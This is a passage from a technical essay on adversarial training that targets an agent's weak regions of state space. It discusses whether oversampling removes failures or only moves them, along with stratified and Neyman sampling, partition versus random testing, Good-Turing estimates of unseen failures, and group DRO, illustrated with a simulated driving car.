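# Targeting adversarial training at discovered weak regions of an agent's state space

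## What the method does and what would count as success

Engineers train a machine-learned agent on its weak regions to make it more reliable. They run the agent, sort the situations it meets into groups, find the groups where it fails most often, and give it extra practice there. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training a system on cases that are hard for it. Researchers have tried versions of the idea on driving software, robots, game-playing programs and language models. The extra practice may make the agent safer in its worst cases, or it may only move the failures to situations that nobody is watching.

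### Agents, states and failures

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. If the agent drives a simulated car, the state of the simulation at each moment includes the car's position and speed, the shape of the road, the weather and the other traffic. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, such as braking or steering. An episode is one run from start to finish. Its trajectory is the record of states, actions and rewards, and its return is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) gives the example of a car that has only local observations from its cameras and sensors, never the full state of the city. Two states that differ in something important, such as a film of ice on the road, may look the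 same to the policy.

The natural distribution is how often the agent meets each state when nobody has altered the sampling. It depends partly on the agent. A slow car reaches fewer junctions in an hour, and Khanal, A V and Rana (2026) note in *DISEIL*, a study of robots that learn from demonstrations, that small mistakes carry a learner into states it has never seen. Retraining therefore changes which states turn up, which makes before-and-after comparisons difficult. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, avoid this by fixing a distribution over the starting conditions of an episode. In their driving simulator, the starting condition is the shape of the track, and the failure rate is the probability that the car hits a wall during an episode, averaged over that fixed distribution.

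Most driving situations are easy. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) examined a random sample of logs from the driverless-car company Waymo. In about half of the sample, the Waymo car was the only road user moving, and in another quarter the others were not necessarily close enough to matter. Suppose a simulated car drives well on open roads and at dry junctions but often crashes at wet ones. If it trains on the natural distribution of situations, it practises wet junctions only as often as they occur in ordinary driving.

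### The training loop

The loop begins with engineers running the current policy from naturally distributed starting conditions and saving the trajectories. They then need a short description of each state so that they can compare states. Khanal and colleagues use six numbers for a robot: two for an object's position, two for its orientation, one for how far into the episode the trouble began, and one for the distance between the robot's hand and the object. For the car, the description might include speed, distance to the next junction, visibility and the wetness of the road. A clustering algorithm then groups states with similar descriptions. If the groups do not overlap, each one is a stratum. Strata can also be based on predicted difficulty. Bronstein and colleagues trained a separate model to predict collisions and near-misses, then used its predictions to divide their data into ten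 equal buckets by difficulty.

The next step is to compute a failure rate for each stratum by dividing failures by visits. Khanal and colleagues cluster only the failed episodes, and they choose which cluster to work on by its size and then by how severe its failures are. A cluster of twelve failures might come from fifteen attempts or from four thousand. The count is a sensible guide for their purpose, which was to raise overall success with very few demonstrations. But a weak region is a stratum whose measured failure rate is well above the agent's average, so finding one requires counting the successes too. Clustering every visited state supplies the visit counts but not the failure rates. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, cluster states from whole trajectories, but they do so to write readable rules that imitate a policy.

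The engineers then oversample the weak strata, training on them more often than they occur in the natural distribution. With a fixed training budget, this leaves less training for the other strata. If four strata each have 25 per cent of the training data and the share for one of them, wet junctions, rises to 70 per cent, the other three drop to 10 per cent each. One network usually handles all the strata, so an adjustment that helps at wet junctions can also change what the car does on a dry road.

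After retraining, the engineers measure again on fresh episodes and may repeat the cycle. Khanal and colleagues ran the whole cycle on five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of input. They collected 20 new demonstrations one at a time, retrained from scratch after each, and scored every policy on starting states not used for collection. Their method had the highest mean success rate in all ten settings, with one tie, and beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.8 percentage points. In a smaller check on three settings, choosing the single worst failure instead of a cluster lowered success by 4.37 points, so much of the method's benefit seems to come from grouping failures. These are overall success rates, so they don't show what happened to each kind of failure.

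### Where the extra weight can go

*Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods that adapt an agent's training data to its current abilities. Its classification includes four places where an engineer could put extra weight on wet junctions.

One source is stored experience. Many agents keep a replay buffer of past experience from which they draw training batches, and the engineer can draw the wet-junction entries more often. Bronstein and colleagues did something similar with recorded driving when they sampled their ten buckets with unequal probabilities. Reweighting needs no new driving, but it can only repeat experience already stored.

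The engineer can also change the start states, for example by starting an episode with the car at the entrance to a wet junction. *Autonomous Curriculum Design via Relative Entropy Based Task Modifications* (2025) describes an optional version of its method that clusters states, picks the cluster where the agent is most uncertain, and starts training from a random state inside it. Uncertainty serves as a proxy for failure here, but the two don't always occur together. Starting partway through a task is easy in a simulator but hard on a real road, and it may put the agent in states it would never have reached by itself.

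Training levels give coarser control over what the agent practises. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze, a terrain or, for the car, a town with its weather. Training in more rainy towns with more junctions gives the car more practice at wet junctions, but also at whatever lies on the way to them.

The last place is an adversary's choice of attack. The adversary is a second program that controls another driver or disturbs the car directly, and it is rewarded when the car fails. The engineer can confine it to wet junctions or let it search freely. A free search needs no clusters, but the car then gets extra practice only where the adversary has learned to make it fail.

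### Three meanings of "worst case"

Worst-case robustness is performance where the agent does worst, and people measure it in at least three ways.

The simplest measure is the highest failure rate among the known strata. It depends on the choice of strata, because a large stratum can have a low failure rate overall even if it contains a small region where the agent often fails.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average performance over the worst given percentage of cases, and it doesn't require dividing the cases into strata. It works poorly on yes-or-no failures. If the car crashes in 9 per cent of episodes, the worst 5 per cent are all crashes, and they remain so until the overall crash rate drops below 5 per cent. CVaR therefore needs a graded measure, such as the return or an estimated failure probability for each starting condition. A test on hard cases is a CVaR only if those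 are the cases where the agent performed worst. Bronstein and colleagues report results on the 1 per cent of segments with the highest predicted difficulty, which is closer to a hard stratum because they chose the segments by forecast rather than by the agent's own results.

The most demanding measure is performance against an adaptive adversary, an opponent trained against the agent after its defence is finished. For two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, Samvelyan's ideal is a robust agent that performs well against any opponent in any variation of the environment. A real test can only approach this, because an adversary that finds no weakness may just be weak itself. Retraining the adversary is essential. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, optimised new attacks against both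 old and new image classifiers. They found that newer classifiers with better overall robustness could still be fooled on some images where the older ones had withstood attack.

The measures can give different results for the same agent. Suppose the car now fails at wet junctions 6 per cent of the time. Every wet junction might be slightly risky, or the car might always fail at about one in seventeen of them and be safe at the rest. The stratum's failure rate is the same in both cases. But Uesato and colleagues show that an adversary with full knowledge of the failure probabilities would repeat the starting condition where failure is most likely, so in the second case the car would fail in every episode.

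### Improvement and reshuffling

Suppose the natural distribution is split evenly between four regions: dry open road, wet open road, dry junctions and wet junctions. The car fails 30 per cent of the time at wet junctions and 2 per cent in each of the other regions, so its overall failure rate is 9 per cent. The engineer oversamples wet junctions and retrains. Here are three possible results, with failure rates in per cent.

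| | Dry road | Dry junctions | Wet road | Wet junctions | Mean | Worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Failures removed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Failures spread out | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Failures moved | 2 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 30 |

Removing the failures is a clear improvement, because two thirds of them are gone and no region got worse. Moving them to other regions improves neither measure. This could happen if, for example, the car learned to brake early at every junction, which helps on a wet surface but gets it hit from behind on a dry one.

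Spreading the crashes out improves the worst region from 30 to 18 per cent, but the car crashes exactly as often as before. This still counts as reshuffling, which means that failures change place while their total stays about the same. The change is a substantial gain for someone who needs to avoid having any very dangerous road condition, but no gain for someone who counts every crash alike.

If the engineer tests only wet junctions, the region that the retraining targeted, all three results look like success. The failure rate there falls from 30 per cent to 6, 18 or 2 per cent, and the lowest rate belongs to the car whose failures merely moved elsewhere.

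Something similar happened in *CARVE* (2026), which trained one policy on a family of circle tasks, then on hallway tasks, then on circles again. Each family had the same 100 test cases throughout. Hallway training raised hallway success from 15 cases to 30 but cut circle success from 80 to 22, so total failures rose from 105 to 148 out of 200. Retraining on circles brought circle success to 75. The hallway stage included no circle tasks, which is harsher than oversampling, where every region keeps some share of the training. A routine training score can miss such a loss. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a coding agent that lost about ten points of reward on tasks it was no longer trained on, while its training score covered only the tasks still in use.

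Training on one region can also improve performance in others. In *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data* (2023), including a rare scenario in the training set, in which a stopped vehicle blocks the lane, lowered the collision rate in that scenario from 0.70 to 0.14. It also lowered the rate in a different scenario, with randomly parked cars, from 0.11 to 0.07. Results are often mixed, however. Bronstein and colleagues found that training only on the hardest tenth of their data, rather than a random tenth, lowered collisions on an ordinary test set from 1.50 to 1.23 per cent, but the agent did no better on the easier segments, and on some measures did worse. It also drove only about 78 per cent of the distance the expert driver covered, compared with 81 per cent after training on the random tenth, so some of the added safety may have come from driving less.

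Regional failure rates can miss changes inside a region, because newly broken cases and newly fixed ones can offset each other, so engineers also track individual cases. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The new failure rate equals the old one, plus the negative flip rate, minus the share of cases that went from wrong to right. In the table, if the failures moved, at least 7 per cent of all cases broke and at least 7 per cent were fixed. If they spread out, both figures are at least 3 per cent. Agents that act partly at random flip some cases by chance, so a careful count needs repeated attempts at each case. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) ran a model 64 times on each of 700 problems before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model did worse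 on 13.0 per cent of the problems after training.

Weak regions are usually rarer than the example of four equal regions implies. If wet junctions make up only 1 per cent of driving, and retraining again cuts their failure rate from 30 to 6 per cent, a rise in the failure rate everywhere else from 2 to about 2.24 per cent would cancel the gain. A change that small is easy to miss in a test of ordinary size.

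The table also assumes that someone has defined the right regions and tests all of them. Retesting an agent on its old failures does not make up for a missing region. Uesato and colleagues retested five agents that had learned to keep a simulated human body standing, using every starting position that had led to a fall during training. One agent passed them all, but random testing still found starting positions from which it fell.

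## What sampling theory guarantees about measuring failures

In the four-region example, the car's failure rates were given. With a real agent, engineers have to estimate them from a limited number of trials, and the weak regions are often the ones they have seen least. Statisticians and software testers have long studied this problem. They know how best to divide trials among known strata and how to estimate the risk in regions that no test has reached.

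### Dividing trials among known strata

Suppose the strata are fixed and the engineer can start a trial in any of them. Write Wₕ for stratum h's share of the natural distribution, pₕ for its true failure rate and nₕ for the number of trials there. The stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is

Σ Wₕ × (failures in stratum h ÷ nₕ).

The weights correct for oversampling, so a stratum that gets ten times its natural share of the trials still counts only in proportion to its natural share. Over repeated samples, the estimate averages out to the true rate however the engineer divides the trials, as long as every stratum gets some. Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) made this point about social surveys, where the strata were groups of districts.

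The division does affect the variance, which is the average squared error of the estimate:

Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) ÷ nₕ.

The square root of the estimate's variance is its standard error, which is how far the estimate typically falls from the true value. Neyman's own formula includes a correction for sampling from a finite population, which is unnecessary when a simulator can run unlimited trials.

Simple random sampling ignores the strata and draws all n trials from the natural distribution. The resulting estimate of the overall failure rate p has variance p(1 − p) ÷ n. Proportional allocation sets nₕ to Wₕn instead of leaving the number of trials in each stratum to chance. This lowers the variance by Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)² ÷ n, which is a large reduction only if the strata have very different failure rates. Neyman allocation gives the lowest variance of any division of the n trials among the strata. It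 assigns trials in proportion to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), which is the stratum's share multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. That standard deviation is greatest where the agent fails half the time, and zero where it always or never fails.

Suppose 90 per cent of the car's episodes start on open road, where it crashes in 0.1 per cent of them. Another 9 per cent start at dry junctions, where it crashes in 5 per cent, and the last 1 per cent start at wet junctions, where it crashes in 40 per cent. The overall failure rate is then 0.94 per cent. Here are five ways to allocate 1,000 trials.

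| Allocation | Open road | Dry junctions | Wet junctions | Standard error of overall rate (percentage points) | Variance relative to simple random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 900 | about 90 | about 10 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Proportional | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Neyman | 537 | 370 | 93 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| By share of all failures | 96 | 479 | 425 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Equal precision in each stratum | 3 | 165 | 832 | 1.65 | 29 |

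Simple random sampling would need about 3,300 trials to match what Neyman allocation achieves with 1,000. Neyman allocation gives wet junctions 93 trials instead of 10, but the open road still gets more than half the trials, although the car crashes there only once in a thousand episodes. This is because any error in the open-road rate is multiplied by 0.90 in the overall estimate, compared with 0.01 for wet junctions.

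Neyman discussed a similar case from a survey of Polish workers. He was reluctant to leave out districts where only 5 per cent of people were workers, even though visiting them may seem wasteful when workers make up 60 per cent elsewhere. His reason was that those districts might contain just as many workers in total, living in quite different family conditions.

Dividing the trials among regions in proportion to their share of failures gives no more precision than simple random sampling. For this car, that would mean running 48 per cent of trials at dry junctions, 43 per cent at wet junctions and 10 per cent on the open road, to match where its crashes occur. The terms in the variance formula then cancel and leave p(1 − p) ÷ n, exactly the variance of simple random sampling.

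The right allocation also depends on which failure rate the engineer wants to measure. An engineer concerned with the worst known stratum needs a good estimate of the failure rate at wet junctions. Ten trials there give a standard error of 15 percentage points, and the 93 trials under Neyman allocation reduce it to 5. Making all three regional rates about equally precise takes 832 trials at wet junctions and leaves 3 for the open road. The standard error of the overall rate is then larger than the rate itself. A test plan that concentrates on the weak region can therefore measure that region well but be nearly useless for checking whether the car crashes less often overall.

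Neyman also preferred many small sampling units to a few large ones, because people in the same district tend to be alike. For the same total sample size, he thought 3,000 small units much safer than 30 large ones. The same reasoning favours many short episodes from separate starting conditions over a few long drives. Consecutive states in one drive are very similar, so an engineer who counts each as a separate trial will think the estimate far more precise than it is.

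### When the spreads are unknown

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the engineer is trying to measure. Neyman suggested a preliminary enquiry to estimate the spread within each stratum, but warned that a wrong adjustment could give a larger variance than proportional sampling. Without such information, he advised sampling each stratum in proportion to its size.

Small pilot studies are unreliable when failures are rare. If the true crash rate on the open road is 0.1 per cent, twenty pilot episodes there would show no crash 98 per cent of the time. The measured spread would then be zero, and the formula would allocate no more trials to the open road. If the true rate were 2 per cent, twenty episodes would still show no crash about 67 per cent of the time, even though the open road would be causing about two thirds of all the car's crashes.

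The remedy is to keep revising the allocation during the test. Carpentier and Munos studied this for numerical integration, where the aim is to estimate an average over a space divided into strata. *Approximate Function Evaluation via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) summarises the problem: the spreads differ between strata and are unknown in advance, so the sampler has to learn the Neyman proportions as it goes. One method keeps a running estimate of each stratum's spread and adds a safety margin that shrinks as trials accumulate. It multiplies this inflated spread by the stratum's share, divides by the number of trials the stratum has already had, and assigns the next trial to the stratum with the largest result. The margin prevents the sampler from abandoning a stratum after a few trials that happen to vary little. Work of this kind bounds how far the actual proportions can stray from the ideal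 ones, and the total penalty for not knowing the spreads at the start grows more slowly than the number of trials.

An adaptive sampler of this type is still designed to estimate the overall rate, so for the car it would settle near 537, 370 and 93 rather than concentrate on the weakest region.

### Partition testing and random testing

Software testers instead wanted to know whether a set of tests would find any failure at all. Partition testing divides a program's possible inputs into groups and runs at least one test from each, while random testing draws from all the inputs together. If each random test fails with probability p, the chance that n tests find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If partition testing runs nₕ tests from each group h, and each of those tests fails with probability pₕ, the chance is 1 − ∏ₕ (1 − pₕ)^(nₕ).

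Duran and Ntafos (1984) found so little difference between partition and random testing in simulations that random testing, which needs no analysis of the program, might often be more cost-effective. Most testers had expected partition testing to do much better because it uses knowledge about the program. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) found the result hard to believe and reran the simulations in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. In the original set-up, each of 25 strata had a 2 per cent chance of failing almost always, and otherwise failed less than 5 per cent of the time. Thirty-two random tests did as well as one test in each stratum. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of strata, the number of tests and the failure rates, and random testing was always at least 80 per cent as effective as partition testing.

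They then changed the model by making the failure-prone strata smaller, so that random inputs hit them less often. In one case, this reduced random testing to 77 per cent as effective as partition testing. They also tried 24 "hidden" strata plus one exposed stratum, whose failure rate they adjusted to keep the overall rate constant. At low overall failure rates, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden stratum had at least a 1 per cent chance of failing on every input. At a 0.1 per cent chance, random testing was significantly better. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partitions help only by directing more tests to places where failures can occur. It mattered much less whether all the inputs within a group behaved alike, which had been the usual justification for grouping them.

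In the car example, the chance of seeing at least one crash depends heavily on how the trials are allocated. A hundred random trials give a 61 per cent chance. Proportional allocation, with 90, 9 and 1 trials, raises this to 65 per cent. Dividing the trials roughly equally between the three strata makes a crash practically certain, because about 33 trials take place at wet junctions. But 98 trials on open road and one at each kind of junction give only a 48 per cent chance, which is worse than ignoring the strata.

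*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews the mathematical work that explained these results. Weyuker and Jeng showed in 1991 that partition testing does well when some stratum has a high density of failures, but can do many times worse than random testing when the failures lie in strata that get too few tests. They also proved that it never does worse than random testing if all strata are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu extended this guarantee to strata of any size, as long as each gets tests in proportion to its size.

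Proportional allocation is never more likely than random testing to miss every failure. With n tests, its chance of seeing no failure is the weighted geometric mean of the strata's success rates, raised to the power n. For random testing, the chance is the weighted arithmetic mean of those rates, raised to the same power. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the two are equal only when all strata have the same failure rate. Chen and Yu also proved that no other allocation does at least as well as random testing for every possible arrangement of failures.

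This guarantee is for testers who know nothing about where the failures are. Chen and colleagues accept that other allocations may be better when a tester has good information, and they do not call proportional sampling the best plan. In experiments on programs with planted errors, a refined version of proportional sampling, with one test in each of n equal strata, improved on random testing by about 7.5 per cent on average, with gains ranging from statistically insignificant to 27 per cent.

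Simeon Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional sampling makes a stronger method imitate a weaker one, and that exact proportions can require an enormous number of tests. A stratum with 1 per cent of the inputs gets a whole test only when the total reaches 100. Chen and colleagues answer that approximate proportions are enough. Their procedure gives every stratum one test, then repeatedly adds a test to whichever stratum has the lowest ratio of tests to size. They also point out that with one test in every stratum, the chance of finding a failure is at least as high as the worst stratum's failure rate. For the car, that means a chance of at least 40 per cent from three trials. This seems a good answer to the charge of imitation, although it relies on having a stratum that captures the weakness, which random testing does not require.

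Some of the disagreement was about efficiency. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defends partition testing and argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* considers an ideal systematic method that samples each error-based group exactly once, and examines how long its analysis can take before random testing finds errors faster. For agents, the answer depends on the resources each trial takes, so clustering is worth more effort when each episode needs a real robot than when a simulator can run thousands overnight.

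The argument for oversampling a weak region is therefore strong for finding more failures there, but much weaker for showing that the agent is safe. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate below one in a million requires about 4.6 million random tests without a failure. One failure-free test in each of 100 strata gives high confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 25. They also observed that tests aimed at a particular fault lose their significance once someone has fixed it, and Uesato and colleagues' retests on old failures support this. Yet Hamlet and Taylor regarded partitions as the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be so infrequent that random testing finds them too late.

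### Failure types that nobody has seen

Everything so far assumes that the engineer has a complete list of strata. The Good-Turing estimate gives some information about what the list leaves out. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations to approximate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all types that have not yet appeared (*The Missing Mass Problem*, 2011).

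Suppose the car drives 10,000 episodes from the natural distribution and crashes in 94 of them. The engineer sorts the crashes by cause into 15 types, eight of which occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next episode ends in a new type of crash is 8 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.08 per cent. Since the car crashes in 0.94 per cent of episodes, roughly one crash in twelve would be of a type nobody has seen.

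If we hide one of the 10,000 episodes at random, its type will be missing from the other 9,999 only if that type occurred exactly once. This is true of 8 episodes, so the chance that the hidden episode's type is new is 8 in 10,000. A fresh episode from the same distribution is in almost the same position as the hidden one, which is why the estimate works. A type with probability q contributes q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ to the average value of the estimate and the same amount to the average missing mass after n − 1 observations. The estimate is biased only because its average matches the missing mass after n − 1 observations rather than n.

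The eight single occurrences could still easily have been five or eleven by chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the least favourable case the estimate's average squared error is between 0.608 ÷ n and 0.618 ÷ n. For 10,000 episodes, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, ten times the estimate in the example. The error for the car would be far smaller because nearly all its episodes are of one type, "no crash". *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an alternative to Good-Turing that had a smaller bias on every distribution tested.

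The estimate doesn't show where the unseen failures are or what causes them. The missing 0.08 per cent might be one type of crash or a hundred. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer sorts the crashes, because narrower categories produce more types with a single member. The episodes must also come from the natural distribution. Under the Neyman plan, rare types of crash at wet junctions would appear about nine times too often, so an engineer who wants a simple Good-Turing count needs a separate sample without oversampling.

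Software testers use the method to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to ecologists sampling insects in a rainforest, where the number of species caught only once helps estimate how many remain uncaught. Crashes are usually too rare to count, so the "species" are the different paths that inputs take through the program's code. After Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library for 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gave an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once and the estimate had dropped to about 0.8 in a million.

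A fuzzer may run a program for a week without a crash. If the monitoring software can recognise a crash, a new kind of crash counts as a new species, so the chance of finding one is at most the chance of finding any new species. This gives the tester an upper limit on the remaining risk, but only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. For example, testing a car in a simulator without snow gives no information about how it drives in snow.

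The Good-Turing estimate can be badly wrong when one trial contains many types at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth test enters a long, unexplored section of code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Counting the tests that contain at least one such element gives 3 in 100. On real programs, an estimator built on this idea had a median error one fifth as large as Good-Turing's. Counting an agent's states would cause the same problem, because a single skid can take a car through dozens of states that no other episode contains, so engineers should count the episodes that contain at least one such state.

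Lee and Böhme's correction reduces an overestimate of risk. When the sampling changes during the test, the estimate can instead be too low. Many fuzzers save inputs that reach new code and vary them, so they become more likely to reach a particular bug as they run. Böhme's preliminary study of six programs found that the estimators performed reasonably well despite this. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. A tester who uses them to decide when to stop might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the safety level they indicate.

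An adversary changes the distribution of episodes on purpose. For example, the car might always crash when a lorry with mirrored sides crosses in front of it at dusk, which happens in 1 episode out of 100,000. The engineer has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing this in 10,000 episodes, and it adds very little to the missing mass. An adversary who controls the traffic can send the lorry every time. The Good-Turing estimate may have been accurate for ordinary driving, but it no longer applies because the next episode doesn't come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

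If the change is limited so that no kind of episode becomes more than ten times as likely as before, the missing mass can grow at most tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.8 per cent in the example. That could be a useful bound for a car that moves to a somewhat rainier city. There is no such limit when an opponent can choose the starting condition freely.

### When training changes the agent

All these results apply to a fixed agent. Retraining changes the agent's failure rate in every stratum and may introduce new types of failure. The old trials tested the previous agent, so the engineer has to sample again.

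Suppose retraining lowers the crash rate at wet junctions from 40 to 6 per cent, but the rate on the open road rises from 0.1 to 0.48 per cent and cancels the gain. With the 537 open-road trials of the Neyman plan, the engineer would expect about half a crash before retraining and between two and three afterwards, and that difference could easily be due to chance. To detect the rise four times out of five, the engineer would need roughly 3,000 open-road trials on each version of the car. Ruling out the possibility that retraining only moved failures from one region to another therefore requires many trials in the region that looked safest.

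The Good-Turing count also has to be redone after retraining. Fixing all 15 known types of crash would not remove the unseen types, and the retrained car may reach states that the old one never visited. A good allocation of trials for measuring failures is also not necessarily a good set of weights for training. In sampling theory, each pₕ is a fixed number that more trials estimate more precisely, but training changes it.

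## What theory says about training on a reweighted mix of states

Training adjusts a learning system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average of its loss, a score that rises as the system does worse. Oversampling a stratum gives that stratum more weight in the average. In this section the strata are groups of starting conditions, as in Uesato and colleagues' tests, so retraining cannot change how common each one is.

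### What oversampling minimises

Training on the natural distribution minimises Σ Wₕ Lₕ, where Wₕ is stratum h's share of that distribution and Lₕ is the agent's average loss in the stratum. If the engineer draws stratum h with share qₕ instead, training minimises Σ qₕ Lₕ. The best agent for one objective may be a poor agent for the other.

Importance weights can undo the change. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe the standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another, which is to weight each sample by its probability under the first divided by its probability under the second. Here, each loss is multiplied by Wₕ/qₕ, so the training shares qₕ cancel and the expected loss is again Σ Wₕ Lₕ. If wet junctions make up 25 per cent of the natural distribution and 70 per cent of training, the loss on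 each wet example is multiplied by 0.36 and the loss on each dry one by 2.5.

The stratified estimate of the failure rate uses the same correction. In training, the correction may give steadier gradient estimates, but it also removes the extra emphasis on wet junctions. An engineer who wants the agent to prioritize wet junctions has to leave the correction out and accept that this changes the training objective.

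### When strata compete

Suppose the car has a single parameter θ for how early it brakes at junctions. The ideal θ is 0 on a dry surface and 1 on a wet one. The loss is the squared distance from the ideal, so it is θ² at dry junctions and (1 − θ)² at wet ones. If wet junctions make up a share q of the training, the weighted loss is lowest at θ = q. The table assumes that a quarter of all junctions are wet.

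| Wet share of training | Best θ | Wet loss | Dry loss | Average loss under natural distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (natural) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Some oversampling improves the worst stratum but worsens the average. Past 50 per cent, dry junctions become the worst stratum and both measures get worse. Byrd and Lipton describe the same situation using a straight line fitted to curved data, where the line has to miss some of the points and the weights determine which.

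Extra wet practice can also help on dry roads. If the car starts at θ = −0.5, it brakes too late everywhere, and raising θ to any value up to 0 lowers both losses. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. A small training step on stratum A lowers the loss in stratum B if the two gradients have a positive dot product, meaning they point in broadly similar directions, and raises it if the dot product is negative.

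Once training on the natural distribution has reached a minimum, the weighted gradients of all the strata add up to zero. If the gradient for wet junctions is not zero, at least one other stratum's gradient must oppose it. Any small step down the wet-junction gradient then raises the loss on some other stratum. Oversampling is therefore more likely to improve every stratum when the agent is undertrained than when it has already reached such a minimum.

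Spare capacity removes the conflict between the two surfaces. Suppose the car brakes according to θ + φ × wetness, where φ is a second parameter and wetness is 0 or 1. Setting θ = 0 and φ = 1 is perfect on both surfaces, so it minimises the weighted loss for any mix that includes both. This works only if the car's sensors can detect the water.

Both surfaces also have to stay in the training data. Suppose the car starts at θ = 0, φ = 0, which is perfect on dry roads, and then trains only at wet junctions. Gradient descent raises both parameters equally and stops at θ = φ = 0.5. The wet loss is now zero, but the dry loss has risen from 0 to 0.25, even though another setting would make both losses zero. The drop in circle success after *CARVE*'s hallway stage may have had a similar cause.

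### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Instead of choosing the shares by hand, an engineer can let training find them. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the highest average loss among a given list of groups:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ).

This is the same as minimizing the loss on the worst possible mixture of the groups, because a mixture's average loss can't be higher than the loss of its worst group. In the one-parameter car example, group DRO gives θ = 0.5.

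*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical algorithm that keeps a weight for each group of examples. At each step, the algorithm draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the model's parameters with a step size proportional to the group's weight. Groups with persistently high losses therefore gain influence on training, and they lose it as other groups' losses become higher.

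For convex losses, which have no separate valleys, Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the parameters are averaged over T training steps, their worst-group loss approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√T. The bound grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, so dividing the states into twice as many groups requires a little more than four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

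In the convex case there is also some fixed set of weights for which the group DRO solution minimises the weighted loss, as 50 per cent does for the car. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so such weights may not exist for them. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which a compromise setting has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Whatever the weights, the weighted average loss is lowest at one of two specialised settings, each with a worst-case loss of 1.0, so adjusting the weights never produces the compromise. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

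Under group DRO, the "failures spread out" result in the earlier four-region table would be an improvement, because the objective depends only on the loss in the worst region. Losses in the other regions can rise without affecting the objective until one of them becomes the new maximum. If one region has a high loss that no policy could reduce, such as junctions where another driver makes a crash unavoidable, the objective gives no reason to improve the rest.

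The guarantee also depends on the list of groups. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) states the usual requirement that every data point belongs to exactly one group. Even when a list meets this requirement, a larger group can contain an unseen stratum. If the stratum makes up a fraction s of its group, its loss can be as high as the group's loss divided by s. When the worst group fails 2 per cent of the time, a stratum that makes up 1 per cent of it could fail every time. The list need not be perfect, since Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO still worked fairly well on one image task after they replaced the relevant attribute with a related one and added four irrelevant ones. However, the substitute they chose was correlated with the real weakness.

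Other forms of distributionally robust optimisation, such as CVaR, need no list of strata. They minimise the loss under the worst distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Sagawa and colleagues warn that allowing a wide range of distributions can make training concentrate on implausible cases. These methods also cannot give weight to anything with zero probability in the training distribution. In practice they reweight existing examples, so a stratum with no examples keeps a weight of zero.

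### Why the weights can lose their effect

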